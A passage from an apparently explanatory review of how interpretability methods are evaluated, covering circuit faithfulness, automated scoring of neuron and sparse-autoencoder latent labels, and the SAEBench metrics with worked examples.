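| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.1) | 46.2% (1.5) | 37.6% (1.4) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.9) | 25.2% (1.3) | 39.9% (1.4) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (2.0) | 18.8% (4.3) | 42.9% (11.8) |

Changing the faithfulness formula did not help. With resampling, Geng and colleagues found an overall rate on these tasks of 18.0 percent when they compared whole probability distributions, 16.4 percent with logit differences, and 17.6 percent with probability differences.

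Because the held-out measure also runs each circuit under resampling, the jump to 53.4 percent shows only that zero ablation and resampling rank circuits very differently, not that resampling is right. Some disagreement was to be expected, since Miller and colleagues had already found that a circuit may need extra components to pass under zero ablation.

The figures for resampling avoid this problem because both scores use the same kind of ablation. But the typical loss is small. A loss of one percentage point corresponds to about one prompt in 100, so some of these pairs might well change order on a fresh set of prompts. Among the edited circuits for the language-model tasks, the loss was at least five points for 333 of the 2,879 pairs that faithfulness misranked under resampling, and these misrankings are harder to attribute to the choice of prompts.

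Agreement isn't always the better measure, either. Suppose a model gives one name a probability of 51 percent and another 49 percent. Circuit X reverses the two figures, and circuit Y gives the first name 99 percent. Only Y agrees with the model's answer, but X's probabilities are far closer to the model's. KL divergence, the measure of distance that Geng and colleagues used, is 0.0008 for X and 1.57 for Y. They would count this disagreement between the scores as an error in the faithfulness score, though it could equally be an error in the agreement score. They acknowledge that the two scores need not match, and that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without using the same mechanism.

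Geng and colleagues think the main cause is that ablation disturbs the circuit it is supposed to isolate. Components inside the circuit still take input from those outside, so changing the outside activations may make the circuit behave differently than it does in the intact model. To test this, they selected 100 misranked pairs in which the error appeared on both sets of prompts and made a difference of at least half a point. They restored the intact model's activations on some of the connections outside the circuits and recalculated faithfulness. This corrected the ranking in 96 of the 100 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about 5 percent of the groups of connections was enough.

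The search tried up to 50 random selections of connections for each pair, and a pair counted as a success if any one selection worked on both sets of prompts. The result therefore shows that at least one of the restorations tried usually corrects the ranking, not that most of them do. Restored activations can also give a circuit information that it would not have computed itself, so Geng and colleagues offer the procedure as a diagnosis, not a replacement for faithfulness.

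In their data, EAP's circuits averaged only 26 and 59 percent agreement on two of the InterpBench tasks, but at least 95 percent on the other eight and 90 percent on indirect objects in GPT-2 small. EAP's earlier poor results on InterpBench may therefore come from a few models. The published circuit for Python documentation gave the model's answer on only 34 percent of held-out runs, slightly less than the average for circuits from three of the four discovery methods. A benchmark that treated the published circuit as the right answer would have penalised those methods for improving on it.

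### Circuits that change with the prompts or the comparison

Makou and colleagues extracted 75 copying circuits that had different edges but were largely interchangeable. This is evidence against treating a difference between two circuits as a difference between two mechanisms, as researchers often do. Part of the variation was noise, since circuits also differed when the team repeated the search with words of the same frequency. They suggest running a search several times and keeping the edges that appear in most runs, which resembles the filtering of unstable components that worked in the 2025 competition.

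To check that their method could detect a difference, they also trained small transformers to follow two different rules depending on a cue in the prompt. Ablation confirmed that six of these models used different components for the two rules, and the method detected the difference in them. On the copying task, the test could reliably detect only advantages of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model, so smaller differences may exist.

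The method of comparison can also make circuits look more similar than they are. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to predict the next step of simple logical proofs. They compared circuits from an ordinary version of the model with circuits from a version trained with 75 percent of its weights held at zero. The two versions seemed to share most of their top ten attention heads. But many heads had equal scores, and the overlap fell sharply when Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random. When they compared groups of connections instead of heads, the overlap was low and sometimes close to chance.

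This could happen in a model with eight layers of 128 heads if only three heads in each version score above zero and a fixed rule fills the remaining seven places in each list with the lowest-numbered heads. The two lists would then share about seven heads even if the versions had no important head in common.

Some of Sheng and Fu's comparisons were more stable. When they ranked several training conditions by the size of the resulting circuits, the order stayed the same across repeated searches or across two ways of representing attention heads. They conclude that a claim about a circuit should specify how researchers extracted it and compared it with others.

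### Expert circuits as reference answers

For trained language models, the closest thing to ground truth is a circuit that experts have already analysed. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) used six such analyses to evaluate an AI research agent. The agent received the components of each circuit and ran experiments to work out what each component did. A second language model then checked whether the agent's descriptions matched the published ones.

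The agent seemed to do fairly well, but some of the disagreements pointed to problems with the published labels. In Pythia-160M, experts had labelled one head in the indirect-object circuit as a previous-token head. On 150 passages of general text, the head attended most strongly to the previous token in only 42 percent of cases. It may do so more consistently on indirect-object sentences, for which the experts had proposed the label, but the label doesn't describe the head's behavior in general.

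The agent could also have known the answers in advance. It ran on Claude Opus 4.1, and when Haklay and colleagues asked that model about the GPT-2 indirect-object circuit without giving it any experimental data, it could list the heads with their positions and roles. To find out how much the agent relied on memory, they mixed scrambled values into its experimental results. Its accuracy fell substantially once more than about 70 percent of the mixture was scrambled, so memory alone doesn't explain its performance. With less noise, its accuracy barely changed, which could be because it remembered the answers or because it could still see the pattern in the data.

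Haklay and colleagues then tried a measure that needs no expert answers. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely affect the model. They used the effect of such swaps to score how well a grouping puts similar heads together, where higher is better. Across five circuits, the experts' groups scored between 0.02 and 0.21, while random groups averaged between −0.28 and −0.18, so the published analyses do capture real structure. But a score of 0.02 is a weak basis for treating a grouping as the correct answer, and a discovery method that produces a different grouping may be right.

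### Who chooses the tasks and measures

Shared benchmarks are the most direct response so far to the complaint that researchers choose measures that favor their own methods. Everyone who enters a method in MIB accepts the same procedure, and its two summary metrics separate meanings of faithfulness that are mixed together in a single score. The results are comparable, but the measure itself may still be wrong. When every method is graded with the same ablation, flaws in that ablation can raise or lower any method's score, and Geng and colleagues found that using another ablation can reverse many of the rankings. CircuitKIT reports several diagnostics to avoid dependence on one number, but this also gives researchers more numbers to choose from if they don't publish them all.

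Shared benchmarks only partly answer the complaint about selected tasks. Researchers who use a benchmark can't drop a task on which their method fails, but the benchmark's builders still decide what to include. Every Tracr-based task in InterpBench is a short program, so a compact explanation exists by construction. On trained language models, researchers keep returning to the same tasks. For example, Geng et al. and Haklay et al. both include indirect object identification, greater-than and acronym tasks.

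One practical reason is that most discovery methods need pairs of prompts that differ only in the relevant information. Seth and colleagues say that the difficulty of writing these pairs has largely confined the work to a few standard tasks. CircuitKIT can generate the altered prompts from a researcher's own data, and two of its main algorithms don't need them. This makes other tasks easier to study, but researchers may still choose tasks because they are easy to explain.

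Benchmarks are less vulnerable to cherry-picked examples than individual papers because they report results for every task in a fixed set. Gupta and colleagues, for instance, report a case in which almost every other method outperformed ACDC. Known circuits also help guard against uncorrected search, since a method gets no credit for finding a subnetwork that performs well but isn't the one the model uses. This protection doesn't extend to trained language models, for which there is no known circuit to compare against.

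Like Wang and colleagues' criteria, the circuit scores don't test what the parts of a model do, so most of the complaint about untested interpretations remains unanswered. MIB's concept track comes closer to testing this because it checks whether changing a proposed feature has the predicted effect. It also has the clearest outside baseline, since it compares SAE latents with plain neurons. The circuit track compares discovery methods only with one another, and a high rank doesn't show that the circuit helps anyone predict or change a model's behaviour better than a simpler method would.

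## Automated scoring of explanations for neurons and features

Circuit scores mostly don't test the labels given to components. Labels for SAE latents are also hard to check because a dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents, too many for anyone to read the evidence for each one. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used a language model to write a short label for each neuron and then help grade it. This let researchers score every neuron in a model, or a random sample, instead of showing a chosen few as earlier papers had.

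### Explain, simulate, correlate

Bills and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, used GPT-4 to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, an older model with 1.5 billion parameters. Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, describe the procedure:

1. Explain: the researchers run GPT-2 XL on 50,000 texts and pick the 20 that activate a neuron most. GPT-4 reads these texts along with the activations and writes a short label.
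2. Simulate: GPT-4 receives the label, without the activations, and predicts how active the neuron will be on each token of a set of test texts.
3. Correlate: the researchers compare the predictions with the neuron's real activations.

If aₜ is the real activation on token t and sₜ is the simulated one, the score is the correlation coefficient

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(sₜ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² · Σ(sₜ − s̄)²)

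where ā and s̄ are the averages. A perfect match scores 1, and unrelated predictions score about 0.

Suppose the label is "days of the week" and the test text is "Rent due Monday or Friday". The neuron's activations on the five words are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2, and GPT-4 predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 10. The score, which is the correlation between the two lists, is 0.79, although the neuron responds four times as strongly to Monday as to Friday and the label doesn't mention this difference. Doubling every prediction would leave the score unchanged, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

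A high correlation doesn't show that the label captures what matters to the model. Bills and colleagues therefore also tried ablation scoring, in which they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how far the model's output moved. The score is

1 − D_simulated / D_mean

where D_simulated is the average change in the output, and D_mean is the change when the neuron's average activation replaces the real values. This resembles loss recovered, with mean ablation as the baseline. It is expensive to compute, and correlation turned out to be a reasonable substitute, so they used correlation for most of their results. They also checked that people preferred the labels that scored well, partly to rule out labels that helped GPT-4 predict activations in a way no human reader could follow.

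### Most neurons scored poorly

The data set covers all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. OpenAI's announcement, also titled *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reports that the vast majority of labels scored poorly and that more than 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, though most of these were "not very interesting". A later count found about 1,700 neurons with labels scoring that high, or 0.6 percent. The average score in layer 10, which Bills and colleagues used for comparisons, was 0.147. Scores were lower in later layers and fell sharply when the researchers labelled neurons in larger models.

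Publishing these results clearly departed from hand-picking. A paper that showed only ten of the 1,700 best neurons would have suggested that GPT-4 could explain GPT-2 XL.

Scores based only on random texts would have been harder to interpret. Most neurons are active on few tokens, so a small random sample may contain almost none of the activity that a label is meant to describe. A neuron with several meanings may also have no accurate short label, even if its strongest texts all share one meaning. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, calculated on a mix of random texts and texts that strongly activate the neuron. These scores were higher, but high scores are also easier to get on this mix, because a label that fits only the neuron's strongest activations can still separate the two kinds of text. According to OpenAI, a score of 0.8 means that the label accounts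 for most of the neuron's "top-activating behavior", so the label may not explain weaker activations.

Bills and colleagues also searched for directions in activation space that were easier to label than neurons. They started from a random direction, had GPT-4 label it, adjusted the direction to raise the correlation, and repeated these steps. The directions they found in layer 10 had an average correlation of 0.718, higher than about 98.5 percent of neurons. But the search maximised the same correlation that the researchers used to judge the directions, which Casper had warned against. The result shows that easily labelled directions exist, but not whether the model uses them.

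### SAE latents against neurons

Sparse autoencoders offered a better test because their training doesn't use the labels. Cunningham and colleagues applied the top-and-random score to 150 SAE latents from each layer they tested. For comparison, they scored 150 entries of the activation vector, 150 random directions, and 150 directions each from principal component analysis (PCA) and independent component analysis (ICA). PCA finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most, and ICA finds directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible.

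SAE latents scored much higher than the alternatives in the early layers of Pythia-70M. By layer 4 they were about level with ICA, and in the final layer they had almost no advantage. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that either the SAEs or the scoring may work less well in later layers. Latents in these layers are often easiest to describe by their effect on the model's next word, but GPT-4 saw only the text that activated them.

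Instead of picking examples for their main table, they printed the first five latents in the dictionary, whose order is arbitrary.

| Label written by GPT-4, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words that begin with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
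| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

The average score is 0.31, and the second label predicts its latent worse than no label would. The highest score went to a label that lists unrelated things, so a latent can score well without having a single meaning. The paper does later include case studies of chosen latents, including one that is active on apostrophes. Removing that latent mainly made the model less likely to predict the "s" that follows in a word like "let's".

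They also tested latents by intervening on them in the indirect-object task. Editing latents from one layer of Pythia-410M moved the model's output towards the output for a different name with fewer changes than editing PCA directions did. This is evidence that the latents separate information that the model uses, though only on a task they say they chose because it was simple and already studied.

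In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, published in October 2023, Bricken and colleagues looked for a single number to measure whether an SAE was working but found nothing satisfactory. They relied instead on detailed studies of a few latents, human ratings of a large random sample, and automated scores for all 4,096 latents in their main dictionary. They ran the automated analysis twice, once on the text that activates each latent and once on the words each latent makes more or less likely.

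An evaluator who did not know which units were latents and which were neurons rated the latents much higher. Blinding matters because someone who expects SAEs to work may find more meaning in the latents. But the ratings came from one person, and annotators in the BERT study had differed widely in how readily they found patterns. The automated scores help because they don't depend on that person's standards. Anthropic also published the activating text for every latent in 90 dictionaries, so readers could look beyond the examples in the paper.

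### Detection and fuzzing

Simulation requires a prediction for every token, which takes a lot of compute when there are millions of latents. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) replaced it with yes-or-no questions. In detection scoring, a language model (the judge) reads a label and several passages, then decides which passages activate the latent. In fuzzing, some words in each passage are marked, and the judge decides whether those words activate the latent.

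Suppose a latent is active on the word "Tuesday" in a passage about a bank raising interest rates. The label "finance" could earn credit in detection because the passage is about finance. In fuzzing, the judge would see "Tuesday" marked and should conclude that the label doesn't fit.

A common version of the score is the judge's accuracy. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) writes it as

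score = (1/M) Σ 1[ŷₘ = yₘ]

where M is the number of passages, yₘ records whether the latent is active in passage m, ŷₘ is the judge's answer, and 1[…] counts 1 when the two agree and 0 otherwise. SAEBench uses a score of this kind. With equal numbers of active and silent passages, guessing scores 0.5, whereas in simulation scoring it scores about 0. A detection score of 0.6 is therefore poor, but the same figure for simulation would put a GPT-2 XL neuron far above the average.

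### How the choice of passages decides the score

A hypothetical latent is active in 1,000 of 100,000 passages. Of the 100 passages that activate it most strongly, 95 mention baking, compared with only 45 of the other 900. There are also 10 passages that mention baking without activating the latent. The latent's label is "baking", and the judge answers yes exactly when a passage mentions baking.

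The label's precision, the share of matching passages in which the latent is active, is 140/150, or 93 percent. Its recall, the share of active passages that match the label, is 140/1,000, or 14 percent. Someone using the latent to find text about baking would find most of it, but the label does not describe 86 percent of the passages that activate the latent.

Suppose a researcher tests the label on equal numbers of active passages and randomly chosen silent ones. The judge gets nearly all the silent passages right, so the score depends on how the researcher picks the active ones. The second row assumes that the strong activations average ten times the weak ones.

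| How the researcher picks active passages | Share that mention baking | Score |
|---|---|---|
| From the strongest 100 | 95% | 0.98 |
| At random, in proportion to activation strength | 52% | 0.76 |
| Equal numbers from each tenth of the activation range, ranked by strength | 14% | 0.57 |

The latent, label and judge are the same in every row, but the score ranges from nearly perfect to barely better than guessing. Researchers use more than one of these rules. Neuronpedia, a website that hosts labels for latents, describes a version of fuzzing that draws active passages from different quantiles, as in the last row. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) samples in proportion to activation strength.

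That paper tests a language model in which only a few neurons can be active at once. For each of 100 random neurons, GPT-4o-mini wrote a label and classified 20 new passages. The average score was 0.866, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary model that predicted text equally well and 0.667 for an ordinary model of the same width. The same-width comparison shows that extra width alone does not explain the improvement. But in 2023 Anthropic reported that its own attempts to train models with sparse activations left neurons with several meanings. Both findings could be right, because a rule that favours strong activations gives little weight to whatever else a neuron responds to.

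EleutherAI, the research group behind these detection and fuzzing tools, warns that random counterexamples (passages that don't activate the latent) are a weak test of a label's precision. If a latent responds only to sourdough, a judge given the label "baking" will still reject nearly every random passage, because few mention baking. EleutherAI therefore also proposed taking counterexamples from text that activates similar latents, which would penalise a label that is too broad.

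### Errors in the best labels

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, demonstrated the same problem in the GPT-2 XL scores, each of which used five top-activating texts and five random ones. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". The label loses points only if one of the random texts contains "2001". If a fraction p of all texts do, the probability is

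1 − (1 − p)⁵

or about 0.5 percent when p is one in a thousand. A label that is wrong about half of what it covers will therefore nearly always get a perfect score.

To see how often such errors occur, Huang and colleagues randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 labels that scored at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put them in sentences. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether the activating words fit the label. They checked the test sentences by hand and found more than 95 percent valid.

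Average precision was 0.64 and average recall 0.50. A typical neuron was inactive on about a third of the text that fit its label, and about half of the text that activated it did not fit. For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" and in a sentence about Philadelphia, but not on "Thursday". The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, averaged 0.56. It was 0.00 when the team paired labels with random neurons, so the labels contain real information.

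Within this group, labels with higher GPT-4 scores did not tend to have higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1). All the labels had scored between 0.8 and 1, a narrow range that would weaken any correlation. The test was also stricter than OpenAI's claim about top activations, because it counted any activation above zero. Even so, someone using a neuron as a detector would need to know about these errors, which the original scores did not reveal.

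Huang and colleagues also tested whether the labelled neurons affect what the model does. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with "2024". If certain neurons represent the year, replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to "2001". The team ran such swaps for several concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. They chose sets of neurons by the scores of GPT-4's labels, at random, or by a simple count of which neurons were active on the relevant words and silent on others.

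On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels had no more effect than random ones. Labels about numbers did better than chance but far worse than the simple method, which had the advantage of choosing neurons by their activity on the test inputs. The results may also reflect a problem with neurons more than with labels, since the team found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. In the first layer, the best fifth of neurons, chosen by the simple method, accounted for 80 percent of the effect, but a fifth is still hundreds of neurons.

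Some labels are too vague to test properly. More than 30 percent of those for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to". One label covers pizza "and related food items", which might or might not include pasta. Another covers sentence-ending punctuation, "specifically periods", so it is unclear whether question marks count. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might work better.

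*NeuronScope* (2026) handles neurons with several meanings by dividing the text that activates a neuron into groups and labeling each group separately. This fits these neurons better than a single label does, but it also makes high scores easier to get. With one group per passage, a researcher could label every group perfectly and learn nothing general about the neuron, so a score means little without the number of groups.

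### High scores from untrained networks

A label can also predict a latent's activity accurately when the latent reflects nothing the model learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on versions of those models with random weights. One version replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same average and spread as the trained weights. Another kept the trained token embeddings and randomised the rest. A third used the weights Pythia had before training.

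They also ran a control that should fail, feeding the trained model fresh random numbers in place of each token, so that the same word had a different input each time it appeared. For each SAE, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 randomly chosen latents and judged the labels by fuzzing. The score was the probability that the judge would rank a correctly marked example above an incorrectly marked one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

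The control scored close to 0.5. In the largest model, the scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped. In small models, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower, which fits an earlier Anthropic result in which automated scores distinguished a trained one-layer model from a random one. The gap narrowed as the models grew, so a check that worked on a small model was misleading about larger ones.

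Random networks can produce latents that are easy to label because they preserve structure in their input. Suppose each input is x = Dz + ε, where z is a list of mostly zero feature values, D turns it into a shorter list of numbers, and ε is noise. Multiplying by any matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z + Wε

The same sparse values z remain, but along different directions, and an SAE may be able to recover them. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more in a transformer.

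The latents themselves were different. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each latent's activity spreads over different tokens, using the entropy

H = −Σ pₜ log₂ pₜ

where pₜ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token t. A latent that is active on one token has an entropy of 0, and one spread evenly over eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later latents respond to more abstract properties. In the random models, it stayed low, because most latents responded to one or a few particular tokens. High entropy is not proof of abstraction, however, since the control with random inputs had it throughout.

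The fuzzing score is defensible here, because a latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" deserves a high score for the label "Tuesday", whether or not the network has been trained. Heap and colleagues accept that SAEs may describe a random network correctly, and they do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks. Their result undermines the inference from "the average latent is easy to label" to "the SAE has found what the model learned". They tested one family of models and one judge, but a researcher who wants to draw that inference now needs a comparison with a randomised model.

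Korznikov and colleagues (2026) found that SAEs with partly random, frozen components scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) found that SAEBench's automated score is quite repeatable. Five runs on the same SAE averaged 0.839 with a standard deviation of 0.004, so a difference of more than 0.016 between two single runs is unlikely to be noise. But the score could not reliably distinguish variants of one SAE design. Chanin also could not check the score against artificial data with known features, because those features have no meaning for a label to describe.

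### Automated scores and the six complaints

Automated scoring did more than any circuit method to answer the complaint about cherry-picked examples. OpenAI published its failures along with its successes, and papers now routinely include random samples. Authors still choose which latents to discuss at length, but readers can compare them with the average latent.

The scores also treat a label as a prediction that can fail, which partly answers the complaint about untested readings. But most of them test only what activates a unit. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make the model capitalise the next word, or it might count sentences, and the label "full stops" would get the same score in either case. Detection and fuzzing don't test a latent's effect on the output, but Paulo and colleagues also proposed a score based on how the output changes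 when researchers alter a latent.

Sampling units at random reduces the problem of uncorrected search, because nobody has picked them for their appearance, but it doesn't correct for the search for a good label. OpenAI raised its scores by having GPT-4 look for counterexamples and revise its labels, which is sensible as long as the final test uses text that wasn't used to revise them. Comparisons with random directions and randomised models help correct for chance, but the early studies used them inconsistently.

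The complaint about selected tasks applies less directly to these studies, since they use general text rather than starting with an easily explained behaviour. For the same reason, a high average score doesn't show that the labels would explain any particular behaviour.

Researchers share a method, but they each choose the judge, the question, and the rule for picking passages. The baking example shows how much the last choice alone can matter. Two papers' "automated interpretability scores" may therefore measure different things, and readers need to know the sampling rule to compare them.

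Comparisons with outside methods were better here than in most circuit work. Cunningham and colleagues included PCA and ICA, and Bills and colleagues compared GPT-4's labels with a lookup table that stores a neuron's average activation on each token. Huang and colleagues' simple method for choosing neurons outperformed GPT-4's labels in the one comparison that involved changing the model's behaviour.

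## SAEBench: one set of tests for many sparse autoencoders

An accurately labelled latent can still be of little use for studying or changing a model. In 2024, researchers proposed several new SAE designs, including TopK, BatchTopK, Gated and JumpReLU, and mostly justified them by showing more accurate reconstruction at the same sparsity. SAE training optimises both reconstruction and sparsity, so this was the kind of evidence Casper had warned against. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that, in the extreme case, an SAE with unlimited latents could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one latent active at a time, and researchers would learn nothing about the model from it.

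The SAEBench team released a beta version of its benchmark in December 2024 and published the final paper at ICML, a machine learning conference, in July 2025. The benchmark has eight metrics, so researchers no longer have to devise their own test for a new sparse autoencoder design.

### Earlier tests with partial answer keys

Two earlier projects had graded SAEs against features specified in advance. One was the study of chess networks described earlier, *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024). Karvonen, Wright and colleagues listed 768 possible facts about a chessboard, one for each of 12 kinds of piece on each of 64 squares. For each fact, they found the latent that detected it best and calculated its F1 score. They averaged these best scores to get a measure called coverage. Their second test, board reconstruction, used only latents that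 had at least 95 percent precision on 1,000 games, and measured how well these latents predicted the board in 1,000 other games.

The team also ran both tests on SAEs from networks with random weights.

| Source of the SAE | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |

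These tests clearly separated trained networks from random ones, which automated labels had failed to do in large language models. But about half of the Othello coverage score could be reached without any learned structure. SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better than SAEs with 4,096 on the usual measures, sparsity and loss recovered, but they scored higher on the board tests.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, made a partial answer key for a language model. They used the indirect-object task and described each sentence by three attributes: the correct name, the repeated name, and which of the two comes first. For each value of an attribute, they calculated

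u = (average activation over sentences with that value) − (average activation over all sentences)

These vectors form a supervised dictionary. To make the model treat "Mary" as "Anna", a researcher subtracts Mary's vector from the activation and adds Anna's. More than 80 percent of such edits produced the same answer as pasting in activations from a real sentence about Anna.

SAEs did worse. Those trained only on indirect-object sentences could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the correct name, but only with more edits. Those trained on general web text often needed 32 or more edits to have a noticeable effect. They did about as well as control SAEs with random, frozen dictionary directions, although the controls had the advantage of training on the task's own sentences. Makelov and colleagues had not tuned their SAEs exhaustively, so better ones might have closed some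 of the gap. The method also requires researchers to know which attributes matter, which they did here only because of years of work on one circuit.

### The eight metrics

The first SAEBench metric is the traditional plot of L0 against loss recovered, with zero ablation as the baseline. Suppose the model's loss is 2.5 normally, 2.8 when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and 12.5 when zeros replace it. The score is 1 − 0.3/10, or 0.97. It is this high only because zero ablation does so much damage, and the rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.8 could still mean the model is much less capable.

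The automated interpretability metric is a form of detection scoring. GPT-4o-mini labels 1,000 randomly chosen latents, then uses each label to judge whether each of 14 new passages activates the latent. Four of the passages do, and the other ten are chosen at random. If none of the random passages activates the latent, always answering "no" would be right 71 percent of the time, so scores have much less room to vary than a scale from 0 to 1 suggests.

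Sparse probing tests whether a single latent can represent a concept chosen in advance. It uses 35 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a biography describes a nurse or whether a text is in French. For each task, the researchers average each latent's activation over each text, pick the latent whose average differs most between positive and negative examples, and train a simple classifier on it. The score is the classifier's accuracy on new texts. The benchmark also has versions that use the best two or five latents.

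Feature absorption is a fault that *A is for Absorption* (2024) identified in SAEs. Suppose one latent is active on words that start with S and another on the word "short". Since "short" always starts with S, the SAE can use one fewer active latent by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and leaving the general latent inactive on that word. The general latent then has an exception that its label doesn't show. *A is for Absorption* reports more absorption in wider and sparser SAEs.

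To measure absorption, the SAEBench team trains a linear probe for each first letter and treats the probe's direction as the true feature. It then finds the main latents for that letter. Where these account for less of the feature than the activation contains, and other latents make up some of the difference, the score for that word is

absorption = A / (A + M)

M is how much the main latents contribute along the probe's direction, and A is how much the other latents contribute. If the "starts with S" latent contributes 1 on the word "short" and other latents contribute 3, absorption is 0.75. The final score averages this value over all words the probe classifies correctly, counting words without absorption as 0.

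RAVEL, which the team adapted from earlier work, tests whether changing latents can alter one fact without altering related ones. An experimenter might copy some of the latent values for "Tokyo" into a sentence about Paris, so that the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the city's language. A trained mask selects which latents to copy. The score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

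In spurious correlation removal (SCR), the researchers train a classifier to tell professors from nurses, but every professor in its training data is male and every nurse is female. The classifier therefore learns to rely partly on gender. The researchers find the latents most closely tied to gender, set them to zero, and test the classifier on a balanced set of biographies. The score is

(A_ablated − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

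where A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained directly on profession. If accuracy rises from 65 to 77 percent and the ideal is 95 percent, the SAE scores 12/30, or 0.4.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) extends this idea to data without a built-in bias. The researchers train one probe for each of several categories, find the latents that matter most to each probe, and zero each probe's latents in turn. The table gives invented results for three professions, in percentage points of accuracy lost.

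| Latents set to zero | Accountant probe | Architect probe | Attorney probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accountant | 20 | 2 | 8 |
| Architect | 1 | 30 | 3 |
| Attorney | 9 | 1 | 10 |

The score is the average loss when the latents and the probe match, minus the average loss when they don't:

(20 + 30 + 10)/3 − (2 + 8 + 1 + 3 + 9 + 1)/6 = 20 − 4 = 16 points, or 0.16

The architect latents are well isolated. However, zeroing the attorney latents hurts the accountant probe almost as much as the attorney probe, which suggests that some of these latents represent something common to both jobs, such as office work. An SAE can score poorly because it mixes concepts like this or because it spreads each concept over so many latents that zeroing a few has little effect, and a single TPP score doesn't distinguish the two problems.

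The last metric, unlearning, measures whether an SAE can help remove hazardous biology knowledge from a model. The researchers find latents that are often active on biology papers but rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever these latents activate, the researchers force them to negative values. They try 16 combinations of settings and discard any that pushes accuracy below 99 percent on unrelated questions the model could previously answer. The score comes from the remaining combination with the lowest accuracy on biology questions.

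### More than 200 comparable SAEs

Differences between published SAEs often reflect the amount or type of training data as well as the design. The SAEBench team therefore trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the same 500 million tokens in the same order, using the middle layers of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The designs were ReLU (the original), TopK, BatchTopK, Gated, JumpReLU, P-annealing and Matryoshka. The team trained each design at three dictionary sizes, from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, and aimed for six levels of L0 between 20 and 640.

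The SAEs and code are public, and anyone can compare the results in a browser on Neuronpedia. After some initial preparation, running all eight tests on one SAE with about 16,000 latents takes just under two hours on a consumer graphics card.

Matching the training across SAE designs changed how they compared. In the first release of *SAEBench* (2024), ReLU SAEs had less absorption than the newer TopK and JumpReLU designs, and the team warned that the field had adopted designs that made absorption worse. For the final version, the team improved its training of ReLU SAEs, which then had the most absorption of all. The team thinks the earlier ReLU SAEs scored well because many of their latents were dead, meaning they never activated. An SAE with many dead latents is in effect a smaller SAE, and smaller SAEs tend to have less absorption.

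### Matryoshka SAEs and the proxy metrics

The clearest example of a design that the traditional measures undervalue is the Matryoshka SAE, which Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. It is a set of nested dictionaries. In their main experiments, the first 2,048 latents had to reconstruct the activation alone, then the first 6,144, and so on up to all 65,536. Apart from a minor extra term, training minimises

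Σₘ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents, and the sum runs over the five dictionary sizes.

This removes much of the incentive for absorption. In the earlier example of dictionary B, the "French" latent stayed at zero on French questions because a more specific latent covered them. If the smallest dictionary contains the "French" latent but not the specific one, the "French" latent needs to be active on French questions for that dictionary to reconstruct them.

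Bussmann and colleagues compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs of the same size on Gemma-2-2B, using tests from SAEBench. The table gives their results at an L0 of 40.

| Measure | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained (higher is better) | 72% | 70% |
| Absorption (lower is better) | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter (lower is better) | 3 | 1 |

A researcher who looked only at the first row would choose BatchTopK. Matryoshka SAEs also did better on SCR and TPP, and their automated interpretability scores were about the same. They took about 50 percent longer to train.

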